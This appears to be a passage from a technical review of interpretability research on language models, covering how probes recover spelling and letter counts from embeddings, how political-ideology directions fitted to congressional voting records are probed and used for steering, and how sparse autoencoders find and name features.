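To find out how embeddings come to contain information about letters, Sato and Sasano trained small models from scratch on altered text. Most of the experiments used nanoGPT, which has the same dimensions as GPT-2 small. In one version of the text, they replaced each token's spelling with a fixed random string, so "she" always became "wij". In another, they replaced each letter at random every time it occurred, so "she" was "xwe" in one place and "dmj" in another. For each version, they trained models whose tokens were whole words and models whose tokens came from byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single letters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair.

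| Training text | BPE tokens | Whole words |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 66.7% | 61.2% |
| A fixed random spelling for each token | 53.8% | 50.0% |
| Random letters every time | 58.2% | 50.0% |

With whole words, random spelling brought the probes down to exactly 50%, as expected, because nothing about how a word is used then depends on its letters. The most surprising result is the 58.2% for BPE on random letters, since that text has no words or grammar. It comes from the tokeniser's merging rules. If T and H merge early, a token ending in T will rarely come just before one starting with H in the same word, because the two letters would usually have merged. The model learns which tokens tend to follow which, and these patterns contain information about some of their letters. Sato and Sasano also tested a tokeniser whose merging rules they had set themselves, and the probes scored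 62.4%. When they replaced the tokens at random, which removed any trace of the rules, the score fell to 50.1%.

English spelling also restricts which letters can follow which. Sato and Sasano cut words into blocks of three letters, so that "enterprise" became "ent", "erp", "ris" and "e". Probes scored 50.1% on blocks that start a word and 80.3% on later ones, where the preceding block limits the options.

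Grammar and meaning also help probes detect letters. Kaushal and Mahowald estimate that 85% of adverbs contain a Y, compared with about 12% of all words, so information that identifies adverbs helps a probe detect Y. Their probes reached an average F1 of 61% using only predicted parts of speech and name categories. Sato and Sasano found that accuracy fell by 3.0 points when they removed endings such as the plural "-s" from the training text, and by 3.9 when they also removed endings such as "-ly". The size of these drops is uncertain because they compare these runs with the whole-word score but also describe them as using BPE tokens.

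Kaushal and Mahowald suggest that models may also learn about letters from variation in how words are split into tokens. The GPT tokeniser treats "dictionary" as a single token after a space, but elsewhere splits it into "d" and "ictionary". Knowing the letters in these tokens would help a model learn how they relate. When the researchers trained simple word vectors on text with random splits in 5% of words, the average F1 rose from 63.2% to 66.0%.

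How much each source matters in larger models is unknown. The nanoGPT score of 66.7% is far below GPT-J's 84.0%, and Sato and Sasano could not rule out that models learn some spelling from word lists and explicit spelling rules in their training text.

### From the first letter to the fifth

Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, asked which letter stands at a given position in a token, a harder question than whether the letter occurs at all. They used four models of about 7 billion parameters and kept only tokens that start a word and have at least five lowercase letters. They first checked whether the models could spell. Given a few worked examples, LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.4% of its 19,724 tokens correctly, while Amber-6.7B spelled 58.9% of its 6,130.

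They then trained MLPs to identify a token's letters from its embedding, with a separate 26-way probe for each of the first five positions. For LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the probes got the first letter right more than 80% of the time. Their accuracy fell at each later position, and the gap between it and the models' own spelling accuracy widened. The split was random, so of two related tokens such as "token" and "tokens", one could be in the training set and the other in the test set. This should have made the test easier, which makes the decline more convincing.

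Hiraoka and Inui conclude that embeddings do not fully encode spelling and that later layers reconstruct it. This is plausible, but the model can memorise each token's spelling in the parameters of its later layers and use the embedding only to identify the token. A probe tested on new tokens cannot do this and has to rely on patterns that hold across the vocabulary. Its poor results on the fifth letter suggest that such patterns are weak, but the model can still get the fifth letter right without them.

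They also probed the models layer by layer during spelling. For example, after a model had written "t o" for "token", they probed the vector from which it would predict the "k". Accuracy was fairly good in the early layers and worse in the middle ones. It then jumped, about 45% of the way through LLaMA3-8B, and was nearly perfect by the end. In three of the four models, the jump came at the layer where attention to the original token was highest, which suggests that attention heads retrieve the spelling there. The scores near the end are less informative, because a vector that is about to produce a "k" has to contain the "k" in some form.

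### Counting letters layer by layer

In *SUBTOKENTEST*, Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026) probed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for letter counts. They ran 39,831 English words through the model, took the vector of each word's last token at every layer, and fitted linear probes to predict how many times each letter occurs in the word. They repeated this with lookalike characters in place of most letters, with random letters, and with random symbols. They averaged F1 over all possible counts, so a probe couldn't score well by always predicting zero.

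With the vectors shuffled among the words, the probes scored about 0.16. The real probes scored low at layer 0, where the last token's vector contains nothing about the tokens before it. Their scores rose sharply over the first two or three layers, then levelled off or declined slightly. From about layer 20, scores rose again for everything except ordinary words. Scores were highest overall for ordinary words and symbols, followed by words with lookalike characters and then random letters.

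Longer words have more of most letters, and the shuffled baseline doesn't control for this. Measuring how much of the score comes from length would require comparing words of the same length.

We also can't assume that the model uses the counts. One task in the same benchmark is to write out the stages of typing a word ("m", "ma", "mai" and so on). Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 2% of these exactly right, and GPT-5 got 99%. The smaller model may have made some of its errors because it didn't follow the format, but a probe's success doesn't guarantee that a model can do the corresponding task.

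### Can a linear probe read letters from an embedding?

Hiraoka and Inui chose MLPs because a linear classifier could not extract letters from embeddings, according to a footnote that gives no figures. Yet linear probes have been used by researchers testing sparse features, to read first letters from later activations, and by Hou and colleagues, for their counts. Part of the difference arises because early layers can put information into a linear form that it did not have in the embedding.

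The prompt also matters. If it asks for a word's first letter, the model has to produce the answer from the vector at the end of the prompt. The model's last step is essentially a weighted sum of that vector's entries for each possible token, so if the model answers correctly, the letter must be linearly readable from that vector. We can't infer from this whether the letter is also readable from the word's embedding.

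But neither explanation accounts for the results in *Linear encoding of character-level information in GPT-J*, a forum post by MW and JB, who succeeded with linear probes on embeddings. They trained one probe per letter, then predicted a token's first letter by finding the probe whose direction was closest in angle to the token's embedding. This was right for about 98.7% of tokens. Their linear probes for whether a token contains a letter also came surprisingly close to the performance of Kaushal and Mahowald's MLPs.

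| Study | Vector | Text given to the model | Target | Probe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MW and JB | Embedding | None | First letter | Linear | About 98.7% |
| Hiraoka and Inui | Embedding | None | Each of the first five letters | MLP | Over 80% for the first letter in three models, then falling |
| Hiraoka and Inui | Every layer, just before the next letter | Spelling examples and the letters so far | Next letter | MLP | Nearly perfect in the last layers |
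| Hou and colleagues | Every layer, last token of the word | The word | Letter counts | Linear | Sharp rise in the first two or three layers |

Much of the remaining difference probably comes from what the probes were trained to predict. The first letter is the easiest to read, and the footnote doesn't specify which positions the linear classifier failed on. The models also differ, since Hiraoka and Inui didn't test GPT-J. MW and JB calculated F1 over all 46,893 of GPT-J's alphabetic tokens, presumably including the ones they trained on. Each probe has 4,096 weights and could have memorised some of the answers, so accuracy on new tokens may be lower. A control task with random letters would help to check this. Even so, the footnote is weak evidence that embeddings in general contain no linear information about letters.

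MW and JB also tested whether GPT-J uses these directions. When prompted for a token's first letter, GPT-J was right about 96.7% of the time. After they removed the first-letter direction from the token's embedding, for example the P direction from "peace", it was still right for about 94.5% of tokens. One possible reason is that the embedding usually points slightly away from the other 25 directions, so their values are often negative. Removing the first-letter direction sets its value to zero, which was still the highest value for 74.4% of tokens. When GPT-J was wrong, it gave the token's second letter about half the time. *Mapping the semantic void*, a follow-up post, reports that subtracting a suitably scaled amount of the direction reliably changes GPT-J's answer. Since removing the direction completely had so little effect, the subtraction presumably had to make its value strongly negative.

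## Political ideas: directions fitted to voting records, and steering along them

Researchers looking for political ideas inside language models have borrowed a measure from political science, DW-NOMINATE, because no program can check whether a statement is conservative. DW-NOMINATE scores members of the United States Congress from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), using only their recorded votes.

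### How votes become a scale

The political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal introduced the approach in 1985. The idea is that legislators who consistently vote together are probably close in ideology, and those who rarely agree are probably far apart, as Nourji (2026) explains in the Brown University thesis *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*. The method assigns each legislator a position, called an ideal point, choosing the positions that best account for the votes.

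Suppose four legislators, Ann, Bob, Cat and Dan, vote on three bills. Only Ann supports the first, Ann and Bob support the second, and everyone except Dan supports the third. If they are placed on a line so that each bill's supporters are on one side and its opponents on the other, the only possible orders are Ann, Bob, Cat, Dan and the reverse. Real votes never fit this neatly, so the method estimates positions from many votes and allows for errors. The "DW" stands for "dynamic weighted". Each legislator's position can drift steadily over time, which puts different Congresses on a common scale. A second dimension captures divisions such as those over region or race, but the studies below use only the first.

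A yes-or-no vote doesn't record the reason for it, so a legislator who rejects a bill for doing too little looks the same as one who rejects it for doing too much. Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, reports the criticism that DW-NOMINATE oversimplifies views on particular issues and reduces ideology to party. In a longer thesis with the same main title, Zhang (2026) adds that the scores describe only political elites and may miss populism and the mixed beliefs of ordinary voters. The link with party is the biggest problem for probing, because a probe that predicts these scores may detect little more than party membership.

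### A probe for every attention head

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, used the scores of 552 politicians from the 116th Congress (2019–2021), counting non-voting delegates, replacements and the President. They asked a model to generate a statement by each politician and started its reply with "In 2019, [name] said that". They then recorded the output of every attention head at the end of this prompt, before the model had written any of the statement.

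Llama-2-7b-chat has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so this gave 1,024 vectors per politician, each with 128 numbers. Kim and colleagues fitted a separate linear probe to each head. If x is the head's output and y is the politician's score, the probe predicts θ·x, and ridge regression chooses the weights θ that minimise

Σ (y − θ·x)² + λ‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error summed over the politicians. The second penalises large weights, and λ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how heavily. The penalty is needed because each probe has 128 weights and learns from only 276 politicians. The researchers split the 552 politicians at random into two halves, fitted the probe on one half and tested it on the other, then swapped them. They measured success by the average Spearman correlation between predicted and actual scores.

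| Model | Best single head | Layer of best head | Best non-linear probe | 32 best heads averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.854 | 15 | 0.855 | 0.870 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 0.846 | 16 | 0.838 | 0.864 |
| Vicuna-7b | 0.861 | 24 | 0.872 | 0.885 |

Small networks did little better than linear probes, so a straight direction seems to be enough. Kim and colleagues place most of the predictive heads in the middle layers. This fits Llama-2 well, where nine of the ten best heads are in layers 14 to 18, but half of Vicuna's ten best are in layers 22 to 29. Vicuna is a fine-tuned version of Llama-2, so the three models are not fully independent tests. The researchers also found predictive heads in the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B.

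Shuffling the scores among the politicians lowered the correlation to about 0.15, which is probably above zero because it is the best result from about a thousand heads. When each score y was instead replaced with sin(10y), which goes up and down several times between −1 and 1, the best heads reached about 0.55. The probes therefore can't fit every function of the scores equally well.

### How much party alone would explain

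Shuffling the scores breaks their link with party as well as with ideology, so it can't tell us which of the two the probe uses. We can estimate what party alone would contribute, though. Suppose the two parties are the same size and every Democrat is to the left of every Republican, which is nearly true of the 116th Congress. A probe that separated the parties perfectly but ordered the members of each party at random would have a Spearman correlation of 0.75. If it also ordered them with an average correlation of r within each party, the total would be

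0.75 + 0.25r

A result of 0.854 would then need an r of only about 0.42, and 0.885 would need 0.54. This estimate is rough, since a real probe also puts some politicians on the wrong side. But it suggests that the probes detect some differences within parties and that party accounts for most of the headline figures. Reporting the correlation separately for Democrats and Republicans would be a better test, and Nourji says analyses that control for party are still needed.

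Nourji also tested how much a name contributes without any political context. In one set of prompts, he asked the model to reverse the characters in a politician's name and output nothing else. He recorded the activations and fitted new probes to the real DW-NOMINATE scores. The table gives the correlation for the best head.

| People and prompt | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
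| 116th Congress, generate a statement | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| 116th Congress, reverse the name | 0.771 | 0.682 | 0.692 |
| European Parliament, generate a statement | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |

Names alone give correlations of 0.68 to 0.77, close to what we would expect from party. Asking the model for a statement raises the correlation by 0.08 to 0.20. Nourji tested the probes on politicians they had not seen, so they could not have memorised the names. But the model learned about these politicians in training, and its activations apparently carry some of that information even when the task is to write a name backwards. Nourji concludes that the probes do not isolate an abstract representation of ideology independent of the politicians' identities.

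### News outlets, foreign parties and photographs

Kim and colleagues were concerned that the models might have memorised DW-NOMINATE scores, which are available online, so they applied the probes fitted to politicians, without further training, to 400 popular American news outlets. The new prompts began the model's reply with "[outlet] reported that". They compared the probes' predictions with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, which has a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning analyst judge each article. The average prediction of the 32 best heads correlated with these ratings at 0.798 for Llama-2, 0.764 for Mistral and 0.720 for Vicuna.

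The results for news outlets are the best evidence that the probes found something broader than facts about individual politicians. News outlets don't vote in Congress, so the models can't have memorised DW-NOMINATE scores for them. Partisan association is harder to rule out, because text about Fox News often mentions Republicans, and a direction for "associated with Republicans" could predict an outlet's slant quite well.

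Results from other countries fit that explanation at least as well as they fit a general left–right direction. Kim and colleagues applied the Llama-2 probes to 411 political parties outside the United States, which the Manifesto Project had placed on a left–right scale. The overall correlation with that scale was 0.531. It was 0.920 in New Zealand, 0.916 in Australia, 0.883 in Canada and 0.845 in the United Kingdom, but weak or negative in some others. Each country has only a few parties, so the individual figures are unreliable. Still, the high ones come from English-speaking countries, where the parties are perhaps easier to compare with American ones and the models were trained on more text about them.

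Nourji instead fitted new probes to 695 members of the European Parliament who served between 1999 and 2004, using scores from a method much like DW-NOMINATE. As the table shows, the correlations were well below those for Congress. The age of the data can't be the main reason, because probes for three Congresses from about the same years reached 0.80 to 0.87. The models may have seen less English text about European politicians, or the European left–right scale may not match the American one, but Nourji's results don't distinguish between these explanations.

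He also tested whether the same heads predict both American and European scores by ranking all the heads in each model on how well they predicted each set. The correlations between the two rankings were 0.85, 0.92 and 0.88 for the three models. The correlations between rankings for the political prompts and the name-reversal prompt were only 0.48 to 0.62. Nourji takes this as evidence of a partly shared structure for political ideology, though not of a shared causal mechanism.

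The wording of the prompts could explain much of the difference. The American and European prompts are almost identical, while the name-reversal prompt sets a different task. Heads that carry information about a person to the words "said that" would rank highly in both political tests, whether that information was ideology, age or nationality. A better comparison would keep the political prompt and predict something non-political, such as year of birth. The American and European probes could also use the same heads but different directions, since each head has 128 dimensions and Nourji fitted the two sets of probes separately.

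Zhang's 2026 thesis extends the transfer test to pictures, using a probe fitted to text prompts. Qwen3-VL, which processes both text and images, turns an image into a series of vectors that pass through the same layers as its text. Zhang averaged the probe's scores over these vectors for each of 550 official portraits of members of Congress, and the averages had a correlation of 0.54 with DW-NOMINATE. For 1,367 images that members had posted on Twitter, the correlation was 0.58 after averaging by member. The model may recognise many of the faces, as Zhang acknowledges, so the portraits are mainly evidence that names and faces lead to the same information.

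### Several political axes instead of one

A single axis also mixes opinions that don't always go together. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, mention France's National Front, which people usually describe as far right but which has left-leaning economic policies. They therefore looked for four separate directions:

- economic, from equality to markets
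- diplomatic, from a global to a national outlook
- civil, from liberty to authority
- social, from progress to tradition

They collected 970 news headlines and had GPT-4o write left-leaning and right-leaning statements about each event, using keywords for the relevant axis, which gave about 10,000 statements. They then fitted directions in eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using three methods. The first was a linear probe. The second subtracted the average activation on right-leaning statements from the average on left-leaning ones. The third took the first principal component of the differences between paired statements, which is the direction along which those differences vary most.

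At their best layers, the linear probes classified 92 to 96% of new statements correctly, averaged over the four axes. The difference of averages got 64 to 92% right and the principal component 50 to 84%, where guessing would get 50%. These scores are hard to compare with the correlations for Congress. GPT-4o wrote every statement to fit a label, so a probe could do well by detecting stock phrases. Hu and colleagues also added "The leaning is" after each statement, which prompts the model to prepare a political label. The label may then be easy to read because the model is about to output it, as with prompts for a word's first letter.

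Hu and colleagues' main conclusion is that some left-wing and right-wing concepts become distinct only in later layers. In layer 8 of Llama3-8B, the direction for economic equality, which they class as left-leaning, had a similarity of 0.85 with the direction for civil authority, which they class as right-leaning. By layer 28, the similarity had fallen to −0.17.

However, the 0.85 comes from the principal-component method, which finds a line without determining which end is left. The researchers have to decide, and they can easily get it wrong in early layers, where left-leaning and right-leaning statements still have very similar activations. If one of the two directions was reversed, economic equality was really aligned with civil liberty, and there was no confusion. The fall to nearly zero by layer 28 doesn't depend on the sign, so the evidence that the axes separate is stronger than the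 evidence that they started out confused.

Separate axes also seemed to help with new kinds of text. A single left–right probe did nearly as well as the four separate probes on the GPT-4o statements, but its accuracy fell on statements from a political quiz and a media-bias website, where the separate probes stayed accurate. The quiz was not an entirely independent test, since the keywords GPT-4o used came from it.

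### Steering what the model writes

Kim and colleagues next tested whether their directions affect what the models write. While a model was generating text, they changed the output x of selected heads to

x + ασθ

Here θ is the probe's weights, σ is the typical variation in the head's activations, and α sets the size and direction of the push. A negative α should make the text more liberal and a positive one more conservative. They asked the three models for statements on nine issues, such as abortion, immigration and free speech, using seven values of α from −30 to 30 and varying the number of heads from 16 to 96. This produced 1,134 statements.

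GPT-4o rated how conservative each statement sounded on a seven-point scale. The researchers had compared its ratings of 21 statements with those of ten people (three Democrats, four independents and three Republicans) and found an agreement of 0.91, where 1 is perfect. With 64 or more heads, the correlation between α and GPT-4o's rating was 0.607 for Llama-2, 0.396 for Mistral and 0.381 for Vicuna. Steering worked best on immigration and abortion and worst on free speech and trust in science.

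In the examples, steering changed the model's position as well as its tone. Without steering, Llama-2 wrote that everyone should have the right to marry the person they love. At α = 20, it wrote that marriage should be defined as between a man and a woman. The direction is therefore unlikely to capture only a style of speaking. On a nuclear energy law passed after Llama-2's training data ended, both steered responses supported the law, but the liberal one mentioned marginalised communities, while the conservative one objected to relying on energy from Russia and China.

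When α went beyond 30 in either direction, fewer than 40% of the texts were coherent. Hu and colleagues found the same problem when steering Mistral-7B on whether inheritance is a legitimate form of wealth. Steering in the conservative direction produced an enthusiastic defence of inheritance at a strength of 2, but at 2.5 it produced a string of phrases such as "believe that support strongly believe". Some subjects, including healthcare, were hard to steer.

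A test by Kim and colleagues shows that the best places to read a concept are not always the best places to change it. When they steered only layers 1 to 21 of Llama-2, the correlation between α and slant was 0.540. When they steered only layers 22 to 32, it was −0.022, so steering had essentially no effect. Yet the seventh-best head for predicting DW-NOMINATE scores is in layer 26, with a correlation of 0.84. The later layers still contain the information, but perhaps earlier layers have mostly determined the content of the next words.

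### Three tasks besides writing opinions

A direction that represents ideology should affect political tasks other than expressing an opinion. Zhang (2025) tested this by steering Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with the method from Kim and colleagues. In the first task, the models classified 240 statements as leaning liberal or conservative. GPT-4o-mini had generated the statements, which covered six issues, in the voices of 40 real politicians.

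Llama-2 labelled most of the statements conservative when Zhang steered it towards the liberal end, and most of them liberal when steered towards the conservative end. Zhang compares this to a change in point of view, since a moderate looks conservative from the far left. Qwen mostly behaved the same way, but Llama-3.1 mostly did the opposite, labelling more statements liberal when steered towards the liberal end. Both patterns have simpler possible explanations. Steering Llama-3.1 towards the liberal end may make the word "liberal" more likely whatever the statement is about. Steering Llama-2 towards the conservative end may make it write in a conservative voice, where "liberal" is more likely as a term of criticism.

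Zhang reports correlations between α and the average label for five different numbers of heads in each model. They range from −0.72 to −0.99 for Llama-2, from −0.99 to 0.35 for Qwen and from −0.55 to 0.94 for Llama-3.1. Each correlation is based on only seven averages, so it is statistically significant only if it is above about 0.75 or below about −0.75. Ten of the 15 are significant, and these are all negative for Llama-2 and Qwen and all positive for Llama-3.1, so the difference between models is probably real. However, the label coding described in the paper would make Llama-2's correlation positive. Zhang's description of what happened matches the diagram of Llama-2's labels, so the coding was presumably the other way round.

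In the second task, Zhang asked each model whether it would vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump "as a liberal" or "as a conservative". With the liberal persona, all three models overwhelmingly chose Biden regardless of steering. With the conservative persona, steering worked roughly as expected on Llama-3.1 and hardly changed Qwen's answers, but steering Llama-2 in the conservative direction made it more likely to choose Biden. Zhang suggests that voting may depend on other representations, or that training the models to give acceptable answers may interfere with steering. According to the 2026 thesis, the persona in the prompt may also determine the answer so strongly that steering has little effect.

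In the third task, Llama-2 had to rewrite the 240 statements neutrally, and GPT-5 judged the results. Steering shifted the rewrites in the intended direction. The liberal version of one sentence about transgender students added "systemic oppression", while the conservative version became incoherent. The direction therefore affects wording and judgements of bias fairly broadly, but it does not control everything that depends on ideology, and its effect on judgements can reverse between models.

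### Why steering can work on a direction the model does not use

Steering shows that adding a vector changes the output. To show that the model normally relies on that vector, we would also need to test the model without it. Suppose the model uses a different direction to choose between liberal and conservative wording, and the cosine of the angle between that direction and the probe's is 0.3. A push of 10 along the probe's direction also moves the activation by 3 along the one the model uses. A large enough push would therefore change the text as intended, even if the model never used the probe's direction.

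Kim and colleagues steered along the probe's own weights, which, as Yao and colleagues point out, may not be the best direction for changing the output. A better vector might have a stronger effect. For the same reason, successful steering doesn't identify the direction that matters. Steering also changes up to 96 heads at once and may produce combinations of activations that ordinary text never does.

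Ablation would be a more direct test. Researchers could remove the direction from the relevant heads while the model writes as Elizabeth Warren and then as Rand Paul, and check whether the two sets of statements become harder to tell apart. If they do, and statements about unrelated topics stay the same, that would be good evidence that the model uses the direction to write in these politicians' voices. A negative result would be less informative, since other heads might carry the same information.

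### Depicting a view and holding one

Even a successful ablation would be evidence about how the model represents the politicians' views, not about the model's own views. When a prompt requests a statement by Elizabeth Warren, the model has to work out what she would say. A probe fitted to the resulting activations finds information about the view the model is about to depict, much as an actor's script contains information about the character.

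Kim and colleagues' examples support this reading. In one, they applied a probe trained on Mistral's activations to each token of an essay that presented both sides of immigration. The scores were liberal where the essay described the benefits of immigration and conservative where it described the problems. The direction therefore seems to track the perspective being expressed at that point in the text, since a fixed opinion of the model's would not be expected to change halfway through an essay.

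Hu and colleagues go further and claim that a model's output sometimes fails to reflect its "internal intentions". They asked Mistral-7B about raising taxes on the rich while steering it to the right, and converted the activations at each layer into the most likely next words. "Negative" was the most likely word until the last two layers, where "subject" replaced it, probably as the start of "subjective". But the steering had itself pushed the model towards the negative answer, so the result shows later layers overriding that push and is not evidence of a hidden opinion.

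Before saying that a model holds a political view, we would want it at least to give similar answers without a persona, when questions are reworded, and on related questions. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing this by giving seven models a political questionnaire in 14 languages, with 11 paraphrases of each statement. Larger models consistently leaned further towards the libertarian left, though the answers varied considerably between languages. Steering shifted the answers in several languages, so whatever leaning the models have is not hard to change.

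A probe fitted to politicians can't easily show where a model stands, because a score of zero may not mean neutral in other kinds of text. Kim and colleagues had each of their three models write 90 essays on divisive issues without steering or a persona. The average probe scores were slightly conservative, at 0.143 for Mistral, 0.054 for Llama-2 and 0.048 for Vicuna. Yet when the same models completed sentences beginning "I believe that", also without steering, GPT-4o rated the results as liberal on average. The prompts differed, so both results could be right, but the probe's zero point comes from congressional voting records, and nobody has checked that it marks the political centre in essays.

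## Sparse autoencoders: how they work and what they find in small models

Unlike a probe, which can only find a concept that someone has chosen and labelled in advance, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a language model's activation vectors from a dictionary of directions, using only a few of them for each vector. If the superposition hypothesis is right, the learned dictionary should roughly match the model's overlapping feature directions.

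Training does not assign meanings to the directions, so people or another language model name them afterwards by looking at the texts on which each one is active. This can reveal concepts that nobody had considered. But the autoencoder may not learn a direction for the concept a researcher cares about, and every name is a guess that needs testing.

### From a vector to a few features and back

An SAE has two halves. The encoder computes how active each feature is, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active features. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, write the two steps as

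f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Here x is the model's activation vector, f is the list of feature activations and x̂ is the rebuilt vector. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each row of W_e holds the weights that detect one feature, and each column of W_d is that feature's direction. The two b's are learned offsets. Training leaves the language model alone and adjusts only these numbers, to minimise a loss averaged over a great many vectors:

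loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the total activation, weighted by λ. The directions have a fixed length of one, because otherwise training could shrink the second term by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

Suppose the model's vectors have three numbers and the dictionary has four features. The input vector is x = (1.2, 1.6, 1.1). For simplicity, b_d is zero and b_e is −0.1 for every feature.

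| Feature | Direction | Encoder weights | Before ReLU | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 0) | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (−1.5, 1, 0) | −0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1.9 | 1.9 |

The decoder adds 1.0 times the third direction to 1.9 times the fourth, which gives x̂ = (1.14, 1.52, 1.0). The squared error is 0.02. If λ is 0.1, the penalty on the activations is 0.29, so the loss is 0.31. The first three features could rebuild x exactly, with activations of 1.2, 1.6 and 1.1, but the penalty, and therefore the loss, would be 0.39. Training therefore favours the solution with fewer active features, even though it is slightly less accurate.

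Features 1 and 2 stay off here because their encoder weights include negative numbers, which tilt them away from feature 4. In the SAEs that Bricken and colleagues trained, features with similar directions also had encoder weights that tilted apart, which reduced false activations.

The penalty on activations also shrinks them below the values that would give the best reconstruction. Newer designs address this in different ways, and Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) compare them in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. A gated SAE computes which features are active separately from how active they are. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature, and a TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of features for each vector. No design is best on every measure, and a low reconstruction error doesn't establish that the model uses those features.

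### A one-layer model with 512 neurons

Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, tried the method on about the simplest transformer that has neurons, a one-layer model with 512 neurons trained on 100 billion tokens. They trained SAEs on 8 billion vectors of neuron activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. Most of their analysis covers a dictionary of 4,096. Of those features, 168 never fired on 100 million test examples and 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million, so the researchers left both groups out.

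They closely examined four features, chosen because a program could check them. One fires on Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. The correlation between its activation and the program's score was 0.74. It misses some Arabic tokens, such as the prefix meaning "the", and other features fire on those, so the concept is spread over several features. The most similar neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages, with Arabic only a small part, so examining neurons one at a time would have missed the feature.

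The other three respond to DNA sequences such as "TGGAGT", to Hebrew, and to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Their correlations with the programs were 0.80, 0.55 and 0.38, respectively. Errors in the programs lowered some of these figures. The base64 program also accepted strings of hexadecimal digits, for which the SAE had a separate feature. The DNA program rejected sequences containing a space, while the feature correctly fired on them.

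To test whether the features affect the model's predictions, the researchers removed the Arabic feature's contribution while the model processed Arabic text. The model's predictions of the Arabic tokens got worse. They also trained a second transformer on the same data from a different random start, and its SAE had a very similar Arabic feature (correlation 0.91).

Four features chosen for being easy to check are weak evidence about the other four thousand. One author therefore rated a random set of features and neurons without knowing which were which. For each one, he looked at examples from the whole range of activation, formed a hypothesis, and scored it out of 14. The score depended on his confidence, how specific the hypothesis was, and how well it fitted both the examples and the tokens that the feature made more likely. The median score was 12 for a feature at a given level of activation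 and 0 for a neuron, which means he usually couldn't form any hypothesis about a neuron. The gap is large, but it rests on one person's judgement of 162 features and neurons.

Readable features would be of limited use if they left out most of what the layer does, so the researchers tested the model with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the neuron activations. The model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides, or 94.5% with the largest dictionary. The researchers warn against taking these percentages at face value, partly because they are measured against removing the layer altogether, which is a very poor baseline, and partly because each further gain may require many more rare features.

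### Pythia, Gemma and SmolLM2

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) had reported similar results a few weeks earlier in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, using ordinary multilayer models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They worked mainly on the residual stream and used the same weights to detect each feature and to define its direction. GPT-4 wrote a description of each feature, and they scored how well the description predicted the feature's activations, where 1 is perfect. The first five features in the layer 1 dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57. One of them, for the letter W and words beginning with "w", scored 0.55.

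On average, these scores were well above those for individual numbers in the residual stream, but those numbers aren't expected to mean much on their own. Independent component analysis (ICA), an older statistical method for separating mixed signals, is a fairer comparison. The SAE scored higher than ICA in the early layers and about the same in layer 4. In the last layer, it had almost no advantage over any of the alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that features in later layers may be harder to describe from the text that triggers them because their main role is to affect the output.

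Training SAEs for every part of a larger model is too expensive for most university groups. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released a free set of JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and some layers of Gemma-2-27B. Google followed it in 2025 with Gemma Scope 2, for the Gemma 3 models. According to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), the new set covers the whole family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Gemma Scope 2 also includes transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a component's output from its input instead of rebuilding the input.

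With so many features available, the interesting ones are hard to find. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) presents an interactive map of 36,864 features from one layer of SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters. GPT5-mini wrote a short description of each feature, and the map places features with similar descriptions close together. It has clusters for punctuation and for programming terms and symbols. Zooming in on the punctuation cluster reveals, for example, a rare feature for dashes and list markers. The positions depend entirely on the descriptions, so a wrong description puts a feature in the wrong place.

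### How a feature gets its name

To name a feature automatically, a researcher gives a language model passages on which the feature fires, with the activations marked, and asks for a short description. A language model given only that description and some new passages then predicts how active the feature is on each token. The description's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, which Feldhus and Kopf call simulator correlation.

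Bricken and colleagues gave Claude 49 passages per feature and asked it to describe the feature. Ten passages were from the top of the activation range, 24 were from lower levels and five were random text. The last ten contained tokens that had triggered the feature strongly, but in other contexts. Claude then predicted activations for 60 new passages of nine tokens each, and it did much better for features than for neurons. It also judged from the description which tokens the feature would make more likely to come next. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing gives 50%.

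The score depends heavily on which passages are in the test. Features typically fire on between one token in a thousand and one in a million, so on random text, predicting that a feature is never active is nearly always right, and even a few false alarms ruin the score. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this problem by mixing the strongest examples with random text. But this mainly tests whether the description distinguishes strong activations from none, so a feature could score well even if its weak activations had nothing to do with its description.

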